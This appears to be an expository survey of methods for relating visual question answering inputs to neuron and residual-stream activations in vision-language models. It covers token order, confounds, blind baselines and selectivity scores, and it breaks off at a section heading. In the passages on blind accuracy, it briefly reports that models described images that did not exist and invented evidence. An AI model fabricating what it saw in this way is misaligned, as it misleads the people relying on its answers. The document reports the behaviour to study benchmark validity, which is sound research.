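# Relating visual question answering inputs to neural activations in vision-language models

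## Visual questions, model parts and activations

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. One of its most common uses is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a person's question about a picture. To produce an answer, the model computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, try to find out what these activations reflect. For example, they might test whether an activation varies with the colour of an object or the type of question, and whether changing that activation would change the answer. Such links are easy to find, but it is hard to be sure of them because the property being studied usually varies together with something else, called a confound. For instance, questions about colour differ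 from questions about number in both their wording and their answers.

Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, illustrate the task with a scene from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple solids. The scene contains a large brown metal cube, and the question is "The big brown shiny thing is in what shape?" The correct answer is "cube". They also ask for the colour of a small cylinder (green), whether anything else is the same size as the brown object (yes) and how many objects fit a certain description (2). The answer to the first question depends on both the picture and the question, though the question alone narrows the sensible guesses to a few shapes.

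The answer format is a third part of the input. A prompt may ask for one word, a full sentence, yes or no, or a letter from a list. In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) put words such as "short" and "briefly" into some of their prompts for datasets with brief answers, and on multiple-choice tasks they let the model choose only among listed candidates. Activations can differ between two runs that have the same image and question but different formats.

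### From pixels to an answer

Qwen3-VL, a family of openly available models, is typical of current designs. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes three parts: an image encoder, a language model, and a small network that connects them, generally called a projector but here called a "merger".

The image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. The patches are 16 pixels on a side in the version with two billion parameters, according to *ReLoop-UME* (2026). *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes the next steps. The encoder multiplies each patch vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It compares each patch's query with the keys of the other patches, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and gives the patch the weighted sum of the values. This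 operation, called attention, is written as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a query or key. It is the only step at which one position takes in information from another. A small feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then transforms each vector on its own, and each layer repeats these two steps.

Next, the merger compresses each block of 2 × 2 patch vectors into one vector, called an image token, of the length the language model uses. A picture 480 pixels wide and 320 high would give 30 × 20 = 600 patches and hence 150 image tokens, of which the brown cube might cover a dozen. From here on, only their content and position mark these tokens as visual. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, they enter the language model just as word vectors do.

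In Qwen3-VL, visual information has another route into the language model, called DeepStack. The Qwen Team add features from three depths of the encoder to the image-token states in the first three layers of the language model. *Counting Circuits* (2026) gives the same account. *ReLoop-UME* places the additions at language-model layers 5, 11 and 17, but those are more likely the encoder depths that supply the features. This matters when recording early layers, because an image-token activation in layer 3 includes visual information that never passed through layer 1.

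The question goes through fewer steps than the image. A tokenizer splits it into words and pieces of words, and a lookup table supplies a vector for each. The model then puts the image and text vectors in one sequence. The sequence usually starts with a system prompt (standing instructions), followed by the image or images and then the question. *RI-Prune* (2026) reports this order for Qwen2.5-VL and another common model, LLaVA-OneVision.

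This sequence goes through the layers of the language model, each of which again applies attention followed by an MLP. The version of Qwen3-VL with eight billion parameters has 36 layers with 32 attention heads each, and vectors of 4,096 numbers, according to *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026). Unlike the image encoder, the language model has a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier positions. At the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every entry in its vocabulary and picks "cube" if it answers correctly. It produces a longer answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the sequence.

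In a chat model, the final input token is usually part of a fixed marker that opens the model's turn, not part of the question. Its starting vector is therefore the same for every input, and any later differences at that position between images or questions come through attention.

### Neurons, heads, the residual stream and how to record them

At each token position a vector runs through the whole language model, and every layer adds its output to it. This is the residual stream. If h(ℓ, p) is the vector at position p after layer ℓ, then

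h(ℓ, p) = h(ℓ−1, p) + attention output + MLP output.

Because the layers are connected only by addition, a researcher can split the vector into the contributions of individual components. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) treats this as a separate method called representation decomposition.

An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer, each with its own queries. In many current models, several heads share the same keys and values, as Liu and colleagues note, so a recorded key may belong to a group of heads. A neuron is one unit in the middle of an MLP. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, though newer models multiply two such sums. It then adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream. Neurons are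 attractive to study because each one's activation is a single number at each token position, which is easy to plot against a property of the input.

These parts don't take the same form in every model. *ReLoop-UME* reports that in the two-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, only six of the 24 layers have full attention of the kind described above. The other 18 use linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. A method that works from a table of which tokens attend to which therefore covers only a quarter of this model's layers.

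In the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the residual stream has 36 × 4,096 = 147,456 numbers per position. One question about one picture, with 150 image tokens and perhaps 30 text tokens, therefore produces about 27 million numbers, not counting neuron activations.

Researchers record activations with hooks, small functions attached to a named part of the model that run whenever that part produces output. VLM-Lens, a toolkit by Sheta and colleagues, does this for 16 base models and more than 30 variants, including PaliGemma, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. The user lists the parts to record in a configuration file. The toolkit then runs the image and prompt, saves the outputs in a database with the prompt, image path and label, and removes its hooks so that they do not affect the next run. *Prisma* (2025) presents a toolkit for vision transformers, the kind of network used as the image encoder. It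 also describes the text-only TransformerLens and the general-purpose NNsight, with which researchers can change activations as well as read them.

An attention block's output mixes its heads, and an MLP's output mixes its neurons, so a study of single heads or neurons has to record activations one step earlier.

### Notation, and three questions to keep apart

An input is x = (image, question, answer format). An activation is a(x; ℓ, p), where ℓ is the layer and p is the token position. It can be a single number, such as the value of one neuron, or a vector, such as the residual stream. A property z(x) is a label that a researcher assigns to the input. Some properties depend only on the image (the scene contains a brown cube), some only on the question (it asks for a shape), and some on both (the object the question asks about is a cube).

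Token positions do not line up across inputs. Qwen3-VL makes more image tokens from a larger picture, and questions differ in length, so position 140 may hold a piece of sky in one run and the word "shape" in another. It is safer to choose p by its role, such as the final token, the last word of the question, or the image tokens that cover the cube. Sheta and colleagues avoid the problem in their demonstration by averaging the activations over all input tokens, but the average no longer shows which positions held a piece of information. It also mixes properties of the question and the picture in one vector, and with 150 image tokens to a dozen question tokens, the picture dominates it.

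With x, a and z in hand, a claim that an activation "represents" a property can mean at least three things.

To test whether an activation a varies with a property z of the input, a researcher compares the average activation for inputs that have the property with the average for inputs that lack it. For example, a neuron whose activation is high for brown objects and low for all others varies with brownness.

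To find out whether z can be predicted from a, the researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, on recorded activations and tests it on new inputs. The probe may predict z successfully from the whole vector even when no single number in it varies much with z.

To find out whether the answer depends on a, the researcher has to change a while keeping x the same, for example by copying in the activation from a different run (activation patching), and see whether the answer changes. Recording activations cannot establish this, however many inputs are used. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* makes the same distinction between passive diagnosis and active intervention.

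A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Liu and colleagues found that for a third of the art-style questions in BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, the language model held the correct visual information internally, so the property could be predicted, but did not use it in the answer. The same study also found the reverse. The keys at some image tokens are nearly constant whatever the image shows, so they do not vary with any property of the image. But in later layers, the visual information stored alongside these keys contains artefacts that make the model worse at perception.

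### Why token order matters

Suppose the image comes before the question and the model has a causal mask. At the first layer, an image token attends only to itself, to earlier image tokens and to the system prompt. So its state after that layer can depend only on those. At the second layer it attends to the same positions, whose states have the same limitation, and so on to the top. For any image token p, any layer ℓ and any two questions q and q′,

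a((image, q, format); ℓ, p) = a((image, q′, format); ℓ, p),

apart from rounding error. The format, too, has no effect unless the instruction about it stands before the image.

This provides a simple check on a result. If a probe on the image tokens of such a model distinguishes colour questions from counting questions better than chance, the pictures must differ between the two sets, because those activations cannot contain information about the question.

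In *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, Gu, Sie and colleagues (2026) trained a small scorer to choose which image tokens Google's Gemma 3 could do without after its fifth layer. The scorer used only the states at the image tokens, which in this model cannot depend on a question that comes after the image. With all its image tokens, the model scored 76.5 on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts. With 80% of them removed, it scored 68.8 using the scorer, 62.2 using a rule based on attention from the whole prompt, including the question, and 58.4 when the removed tokens were chosen at random. In sample charts from the experiments, the remaining tokens lay mostly on titles, axis labels and the ends of bars. The scorer probably did well because chart questions are mostly about the same few places, and it learned during training where those are. Seen alone, the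 scores could easily be mistaken for evidence that image tokens encode what the question is about.

The mask also applies within the image. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) points out that image tokens are ordered left to right and top to bottom, so the top-left token receives no information from the rest of the image inside the language model. It may still carry information about the whole scene, because the image encoder has already let the patches exchange information. Gemma 3 relaxes the mask for images only, so its image tokens attend to one another in both directions but still not to a question that follows.

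Putting the question before the image changes the states at image tokens modestly on average, but a good deal in some places. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL by comparing these states with those the model computes for the image alone, using cosine similarity (1 means the same direction). With the question last, the mean similarity was 0.91, and the gap from 1 came from the system prompt. With the question first, the mean was 0.86, and similarity fell as low as 0.62 for the most affected patches.

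Putting the question before the image lets the image tokens reflect the question, but it can also lower accuracy. In the same experiments, accuracy fell from 35.1% to 27.0% on NaturalBench, a set of paired yes/no questions that a model must get right as a group. Four of the five models compared did worse with the question first, Qwen2.5-VL by 17.5 points, while Gemma 3 showed no clear difference. The older LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to every question.

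Abhinandan and colleagues traced the loss to the final token, which takes in little from a question hundreds of image tokens earlier. Blocking the final token's direct attention to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points when the question came last, but not at all when it came first. Blocking its direct attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with the question first, but not at all with the question last. The image could still have influenced the answer in that last case, because the question tokens sit between the image and the final token and can pass visual information along. Both set-ups also began below 60% correct on yes/no questions, so there was not much accuracy to lose. Even so, the model computed its answer by a different route when the order changed, so a link between inputs and activations found under one order may not hold under the other.

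In some models, image tokens can attend to the question by design. PaliGemma, an open Google model from 2024, applies a causal mask only to the answer. Its image and prompt tokens all attend to one another so that image tokens can "lookahead" at the task (Beyer, Steiner and colleagues, 2024, *PaliGemma*). T5Gemma 2 splits the language model into one half that processes the input and another that writes the answer, and all tokens in the input half attend to one another (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025, *T5Gemma 2*). *LLaDA-V* (2025) describes a model with no causal mask, where image tokens attend even to the positions where the answer is being generated. An image-token activation in that model can therefore reflect the answer itself.

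In InstructBLIP, Dai and colleagues keep the image encoder frozen and give it only the image, although the model is often thought to have a question-aware encoder. The question goes into a connecting module called the Q-Former, where a fixed set of learned vectors takes in the question and extracts features from the encoder's output. The question can therefore affect the image tokens that reach the language model, but not the encoder's activations. Removing the question from the Q-Former lowered accuracy on the science benchmark ScienceQA from 70.4 to 63.4.

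Some encoders do take the question as input. QA-ViT (*Question Aware Vision Transformer for Multimodal Reasoning*, 2024) fuses an encoding of the question into the layers of a frozen vision model. *QID* (2025) summarises the question in a single vector and injects it into the encoder's attention blocks.

| Model and order | Can the image encoder's output depend on the question? | Can image-token states in the language model depend on it? |
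|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, image first | No | No |
| Qwen3-VL, question first | No | Yes |
| Gemma 3, image first | No | No |
| PaliGemma | No | Yes |
| T5Gemma 2 | No | Yes |
| LLaDA-V | No | Yes |
| InstructBLIP | No | Yes, through the Q-Former |
| QA-ViT and QID | Yes | Yes |

Comparing Gemma 3 with T5Gemma 2 is an imperfect test of what access to the question changes. Zhang and colleagues started T5Gemma 2 from Gemma 3's weights and kept the same image encoder, but they then trained it on about two trillion further tokens. A difference between the two models' image tokens could therefore come from the attention mask or from the extra training.

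## How an uncontrolled variable creates a false link

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one unit of a VLM responds more to counting questions than to colour questions. Let z be 1 for a counting question and 0 for a colour question, and let c be another property of the input, also either 1 or 0. In the simplest case, their effects on the unit's activation add up:

a = βz + γc + noise.

Here β is the effect of question type, γ is the effect of the other property, and the noise averages zero for both types of question. The researcher takes the average activation for counting questions and subtracts the average for colour questions. The first average is β plus γ times the share of counting questions that have property c. The second is just γ times the share of colour questions that have it. The expected difference is therefore

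β + γ[P(c=1 | z=1) − P(c=1 | z=0)],

where P(c=1 | z=1) and P(c=1 | z=0) are those two shares. Everything after β is error, which statisticians call omitted variable bias. It disappears if c has no effect on the unit, or if c is equally common in both groups.

Suppose a unit at the final token, where activations can depend on both the image and the question, responds only to indoor scenes, so that γ = 1 and β = 0. Of 100 counting questions, 80 are about indoor scenes, because people often ask how many chairs or cups there are. Of 100 colour questions, only 20 are, because most are about cars and coats in the street. The unit's average activation is therefore 0.8 for counting questions and 0.2 for colour questions. The difference of 0.6 suggests that the unit responds more to counting, although its activation would be the same for any two questions about the same image.

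A larger sample doesn't help, since the shares stay the same. A significance test doesn't help either, because even with these 200 questions the difference is more than ten standard errors from zero. The error can also hide a real link. If the unit truly preferred colour questions by the same amount (β = −0.6), the two effects would cancel and the researcher would find no difference.

### Crossing, matching, stratifying and regression

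The cleanest remedy is to collect equal numbers of all four combinations of question type and scene type. With 50 indoor and 50 outdoor scenes for each question type, both averages are 0.5 and their difference is zero. This works whatever the size of γ. Comparing the average activations for the four combinations also reveals a unit that responds to counting questions only in indoor scenes, which the additive formula leaves out.

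Crossing requires control over the inputs. With an existing dataset, a researcher can instead match questions, pairing a counting question with a colour question about the same type of scene. The example has 20 such pairs indoors and 20 outdoors, which leaves 120 of the 200 questions unused. Pairing two questions about the same picture is better still, because the scene, lighting, clutter and all other image properties are then equal, including unlabelled ones.

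In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish responses where the model gave much the same answer with and without the image from responses where it said, without the image, that it could not answer. They matched responses in pairs, using lightly reworded versions of one question about one image. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, a two-layer probe on the residual stream correctly classified 72.7% of unmatched responses but only 60.4% of matched ones. Some of that gap probably came from differences in topic or style that matching removed. But the unmatched set was also larger, and a linear probe showed no such drop (59.0% unmatched, 61.2% matched).

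Stratifying keeps all the data. The researcher computes the difference between question types separately for indoor scenes (1 − 1 = 0) and outdoor scenes (0 − 0 = 0), then averages the two differences. But holding many variables constant soon makes the groups too small.

Regression estimates β and γ together from all the questions. It can handle many variables at once, including continuous ones such as an object's size, but only if the effects have the form the equation assumes. When the activation is a vector, researchers often subtract the part of each number that c predicts. This removes differences in the averages, but c may also affect how widely a neuron's activation varies or how two neurons vary together, and a flexible probe can still use those differences.

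Neuroscientists who predict mental states or traits from brain scans have the same problem. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, point out that one cannot tell from a successful prediction which source of information the classifier used. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* compares regression with counterbalancing, which evens out the groups by dropping or repeating participants. The confounds were sex and recruitment site. To check whether a method had worked, the researchers also predicted sex and site from the scans, and alcohol misuse from sex and site alone.

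That last check is easy to repeat. In the example, a rule can ignore the activations, guess "counting" for every indoor scene and "colour" for every outdoor one, and be right 80% of the time. After scene type and question type are crossed, the same rule is right 50% of the time.

### Variables that never come apart

Suppose that all the counting questions are about indoor scenes and all the colour questions are about outdoor ones. Then z = c for every input, and the equation reduces to a = (β + γ)z + noise. The data determine the sum of the two effects but not each effect separately. Matching finds no pairs, every stratum contains only one type of question, and regression has infinitely many equally good solutions. Separating the effects requires different inputs.

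Existing benchmarks come close to this. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined questions in CV-Bench about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that included them, and bookcases in none of 42. On these questions, a unit that responds to books would look like a unit that responds to the closer object. A stratified estimate for books would depend on the four exceptions, and none is possible for bookcases because they were never closer. Regression would still produce an estimate, but by extrapolating from other objects. Vertical position and distance also seldom vary independently in ordinary photographs.

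It may also be that nobody has thought of c. *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal et al., 2026) looks for unanticipated associations in models that rank images by how well they fit a text query. A captioning model describes every image, and the method compares how often each element appears in the top-ranked images with how often it appears in the whole set. In a search of portraits for "good", for instance, one model ranked smiling faces too high.

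Suppose the captioner reports an element in a share t of the images that contain it and a share f of those that don't, and that these rates are the same in the top-ranked images as in the rest. The expected observed difference is then (t − f) times the true difference, so the captioner's mistakes don't reverse its sign as long as t exceeds f. Parent and colleagues did not study VQA, but a researcher could rank inputs by a neuron's activation instead and make the same comparison.

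### Adjustments that create a bias

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) shows that adjusting for some variables introduces errors where there were none, so it is not always safe to adjust for every recorded variable. One kind of bad control is a variable that the property under study affects. Suppose that counting questions activate a unit in layer 10, which in turn activates the unit of interest in layer 20. Among questions with the same layer-10 activation, counting and colour questions no longer differ at layer 20, so the adjusted effect is zero even though the layer-20 unit depends on question type.

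Adjusting for the layer-10 unit is a mistake if the claim is that the other unit responds to question type by any route. It can be right if the claim is about the effect of question type that remains when the layer-10 unit is held constant, though a hidden variable that affects both units would then bias the result. In VQA, this choice matters most when deciding whether to adjust for the answer. Counting questions have numbers as answers, so adjusting for "the answer is a number" removes much of what makes them counting questions. But a claim that a unit encodes the question rather than the expected answer requires separating the two.

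Keeping only the questions that the model answered correctly also adjusts for a consequence. Researchers may do this so that the activations come only from runs in which the model succeeded. In the crossed design, suppose the model gets 90% of colour questions right in both types of scene, but gets 90% of counting questions right outdoors and only 30% in cluttered rooms.

| Questions used | Counting questions about indoor scenes | Colour questions about indoor scenes | Apparent preference for counting |
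|---|---|---|---|
| As first collected | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Crossed | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 |
| Crossed, correct answers only | 15 of 60 | 45 of 90 | −0.25 |

After filtering, scene type and question type are no longer independent, so the indoor-scene unit now seems to respond more to colour questions. Stratifying by scene would correct this because scene type is recorded, but the bias would remain if the cause were an unlabelled property such as blur. The filter would not introduce this bias if indoor scenes reduced accuracy by the same factor for both question types. Counting the remaining questions for each combination of scene and question type would help check this.

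Selecting questions because a model answered them wrongly has a similar effect. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used errors made by OpenAI's GPT-4o to build a benchmark of misleading associations in images, such as an umbrella that leads a model to answer "rainy" on a sunny day. GPT-4o scored 15.3% on the 124 original items, far below the 40.7% expected from guessing, but 47.0% on generated images with the same misleading features. All 15 models tested scored higher on the generated images, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the images' simplicity. However, GPT-4o gained 32 points while the others gained between 2 and 21, so much of its low score on the originals probably came from the selection.

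### Answering without the picture

In VQA data, the wording of a question and its correct answer are strongly associated, which researchers noticed early because models could do surprisingly well without the image. *Ask Your Neurons* (Malinowski, Rohrbach and Fritz, 2016) tested a model on DAQUAR, a set of about 12,500 questions on photographs of rooms. The model answered 19.4% correctly with the image and 17.2% from the question alone. People scored 50.2% with the image and about 7% without it. The model's advantage over people who couldn't see the image probably came from learning which answers the dataset favours.

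The larger VQA dataset had the same weakness. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot et al., 2016) reports that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time. One reason is that people wrote the questions while looking at the picture, so they seldom asked about a clock tower unless there was one.

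These regularities can mislead a study of activations as easily as a study of accuracy. If z is "the correct answer is yes" and c is "the question begins 'Do you see a'", a unit that responds to the opening words will seem to respond to the presence of the object. Goyal and colleagues point out that making "yes" and "no" equally common overall would not help, because the answers could still be skewed within each kind of question. Separating z from c requires varying the answer while keeping the question the same.

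To build the VQA v2 dataset, annotators looked for a second image for every question. They saw the question, its answer and the 24 images most similar to the original, and picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new image. The dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. A question-only model trained on the old data scored 48.2% on the old questions and 41.4% on the balanced ones. The accuracy of the best model with access to the image also fell, from 60.4% to 54.2%, and recovered to 59.1% when the model was trained on the full balanced set.

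The balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, annotators found no suitable image, sometimes because the object was too small to appear in the similar pictures and sometimes because the answer hardly ever varies, as with "What color is the banana?" In ordinary photographs the answer to that question is almost always "yellow", so no adjustment can separate a response to the question from a response to the answer. In about 9% of cases, the new image had the same answer as the old one. The pairs control for the wording of the question, but the two images are different photographs, so their scenes differ in more than the property that the question asks about.

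A stricter score counts a pair of images as correct only if the model answers the question correctly for both. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) uses this score for pairs of cartoon-like scenes with opposite yes/no answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer for both scenes, so it gets every pair wrong. The paper notes that no other measure gives blind guessing a score of zero.

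*Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports accuracy on the balanced pairs in VQA v2 for the model that won that year's VQA Challenge. A single network scored 63.15% overall but only 34.66% on balanced pairs. Guessing from the question doesn't explain the whole gap. A model that was right 63% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would get both answers right in about 40% of pairs. The overall score also gives partial credit when annotators disagree, whereas the pair score requires full marks on both answers.

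### Blind accuracy in 2026

Newer benchmarks have not solved the problem, partly because language models now encode much more knowledge. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models the text of 23,250 questions from 18 popular benchmarks, without the images. The models averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on the university-level MMMU. Yuan and colleagues discarded questions that the models answered correctly more than half the time (more than 80% for yes/no questions), which removed 40.7% of the total.

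Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, compared the accuracy of four leading models with and without images on six benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. That ratio does not correct for chance. On a yes/no test, a model with 80% accuracy that guessed at random without the image would still keep 62.5% of its accuracy. Chance is a less plausible explanation for their other result. They trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on new questions from the same benchmark.

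Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. In the second case, it described an image that did not exist and answered accordingly. Telling the model that the image is missing can therefore make a question-only baseline too low.

A blind test measures what a model already knows or can guess, but not what it could learn from patterns in the benchmark. To measure that, Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on the questions and answers in four-fifths of a benchmark and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had covered every question. Training raised the score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, a spatial-reasoning benchmark whose questions follow templates. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU's multiple-choice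 questions, training made almost no difference, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of them correctly without the image, so it was mostly relying on prior knowledge.

This distinction matters for work on activations because a probe, too, can learn a pattern in the dataset that the VLM does not use.

*Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, by Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026), shows that such a pattern can be hard to detect. They made four-option questions about ten-second driving clips. Google's Gemini 2.5 worded the correct manoeuvre and invented three wrong answers. Correct answers were equally common in every position, and a manual check of a sample found no obvious giveaways. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1% and Qwen2-VL, a smaller open model, scored 29.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. But after training on the questions, an even smaller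 version of Qwen2-VL learned to recognise how the wrong answers were worded. With the video blanked out, it scored 91.9% on the questions that did not offer "agent not visible" as an option.

Kulgod and colleagues then took the wrong options from the correct answers to other questions, changing only the name of the vehicle or person. Right and wrong options now came from the same source, and blind accuracy after training fell to 27.9%. Accuracy with the video also fell, from 93.8% to 75.7%, but rose to 88.1% when they trained the image encoder and projector along with the rest of the model.

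Deleting suspect questions is easier than rewriting them, but it can create new imbalances among the questions that remain. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench with filters based on answer statistics. For a model trained on similar questions, the score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and the score with the video fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7. But the filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3% of the easy ones. A difference in activations between question types in the reduced set could therefore come from a difference in difficulty.

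Some recent benchmarks are hard to solve from the text alone. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a 2026 benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, has 522 tasks. Without the images and videos, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved only four of them on all three attempts. It solved 67 at least once, mostly by guessing between two possible answers. However, one question mentions a "muddy channel" and "rescue workers", from which the model inferred a flash flood and invented uprooted trees as evidence.

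*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) applies the blind test directly to activations, studying whether a VLM's internal states reveal that a question has no answer in the picture. Probes on Qwen2.5-VL's representations of the question text alone separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly in one test set and almost perfectly in another. The makers of those sets had produced the unanswerable questions by removing the correct option or using stock phrases. In a third set, the image alone was enough, because masking part of a table had left visible traces. On VAD-R, a newer set of 300 questions, probes did no better than chance, with 48.2% accuracy from the question alone and 47.6% from the image alone.

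## Finding neurons that respond to a kind of input

Many studies of VLMs look for single neurons that are more active for one class of input than for others, a difference called selectivity. The researcher sorts inputs into classes, such as counting questions and colour questions, and records every neuron's activations on each input. A neuron has a separate activation at each token position, so the researcher pools these into one number per class. A formula turns each neuron's numbers into a selectivity score, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring neurons, perhaps the top 1%. To check the result, the researcher switches these neurons off by setting their activations to zero. If the neurons matter for counting questions, this should reduce the model's accuracy on those questions more than switching off the same number of random neurons does.

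### Selectivity scores

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, compared several scores that all start from a neuron's firing probability. For a class c, this is

P(c) = tokens in class c where the activation is above zero / all tokens in class c.

The simplest score is P(c) itself. Another is the difference from the average over all classes, |P(c) − P̄|. A third is entropy, which measures how evenly the firing is spread over the classes. Dividing each P(c) by the sum over all classes gives shares p(c), and the entropy is

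H = −Σ p(c) log p(c).

Low entropy means the neuron fires mostly for a few classes. Zhao and colleagues also introduced a margin score, which is the neuron's highest firing probability for any class minus its second highest. The score counts only towards the class with the highest probability.

The scores can disagree, as these two invented neurons show:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Firing probability, counting questions | 0.30 | 0.12 |
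| Firing probability, colour questions | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Firing probability, location questions | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Difference from average, counting questions | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Entropy (lower is more selective) | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Margin | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Firing probability and the difference from average both rank A above B as a counting neuron, although A fires almost as often for colour questions. Entropy and the margin rank B higher. Because the difference from average ignores the sign, it also gives A its highest score (0.18) for location questions, where A hardly ever fires.

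The preprint of the same paper (Zhao, Choenni and colleagues, 2025) defines this score differently, as the neuron's average positive activation for one class minus its average for the others, which keeps the sign of the difference. Both versions of the paper report identical results for the score, so it is unclear which formula produced them.

All these scores compare classes without adjusting for other differences between them, so a confound such as scene type biases the scores just as it biases a simple difference in averages.

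### Pooling over tokens

Suppose each input has 150 image tokens, 12 question tokens and one final token. An "image neuron" fires at 40% of image tokens in the pictures that come with counting questions, and at 30% in the pictures that come with colour questions. A "word neuron" fires at three question tokens in every counting question and at none in colour questions. An "end neuron" fires at the final token for 90% of counting questions and 10% of colour questions. At all other positions, the three neurons fire equally often for both classes. The difference in firing probability then depends on the choice of tokens:

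| Tokens pooled | Image neuron | Word neuron | End neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 163 | 0.092 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| Image tokens | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Question tokens | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Final token | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

Pooling over all tokens ranks the image neuron first, but its preference can only reflect a difference between the pictures. The image comes before the question, so the causal mask prevents the question from affecting activations at the image tokens. The word neuron might respond to "many" in any sentence. The end neuron is the best candidate for one that reflects the type of question, though it might instead reflect a prediction that the answer will be a number.

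Zhao and colleagues pooled over image and text tokens together. Their formula sums over the tokens of all inputs before dividing, so a picture with 600 image tokens counts four times as much as one with 150. Averaging within each input first would give every input the same weight.

### Visual, text and multimodal neurons

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. One neuron was active for images of Spider-Man, both photographs and drawings, and for images of the written word "spider".

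Two groups applied the term to language models in 2023, looking for neurons that turn visual information into a particular output word. *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods. One uses the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the neuron's activation would change the word's score. The other multiplies the activation by the neuron's direct effect on that score. Both depend on a single next token, so neither can handle a multi-token concept such as "fire hydrant" as a whole.

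In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) called a neuron "multimodal" if it was active at both image and text tokens. They ran LLaVA-1.5 on about 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions. The model's 32 layers have 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 in total. For each neuron, they took the 50 samples with the highest activations and rescaled the values so that the maximum was 10.

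A sample was "visual" if the neuron's activation exceeded 2 on more than four image tokens, and "text" if it exceeded 3 on more than two text tokens. Samples that met both conditions were "multimodal", and those that met neither were "unknown". For about 14.2% of neurons, more than 80% of samples were text. Another 5.4% of neurons passed the same 80% threshold for visual samples, 5.5% for multimodal and 5.7% for unknown. The remaining 69% or so had no clear type.

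These shares depend on the thresholds. A neuron that fires strongly at only one or two tokens per sample counts as unknown, however selective it is. When Xu and colleagues removed the 14.6% of neurons most likely to be unknown, VQA accuracy fell from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 54.3%, so the unknown neurons mattered less than average but still contributed to accuracy.

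The text in this experiment described the picture, so the two varied together. One neuron was active at image patches showing doughnuts and at the word "doughnuts". Its activation at the word could come from the word itself or, through attention, from the picture. Pairing the same description with a different picture would help distinguish these possibilities. The data also contained no visual questions, so the labels provide little evidence about how the neurons respond when the question changes.

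Xu and colleagues then had GPT-4o describe what each neuron responded to. For one neuron, the five pictures with the highest activations were all indoor scenes, and GPT-4o described them as "things related to indoor settings or rooms". When they marked the patches where the neuron was active, the description changed to "things related to lamps". Lamps and rooms appear together in photographs, so it is impossible to tell from the top pictures alone which of the two the neuron responds to.

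To check such descriptions, they used other models to predict each neuron's activations from its description and correlated the predictions with the real values. The average correlation was 0.24 for text neurons and 0.16 for visual neurons. For visual neurons, descriptions based on randomly chosen samples did almost as well, at 0.14.

### Culture-sensitive neurons

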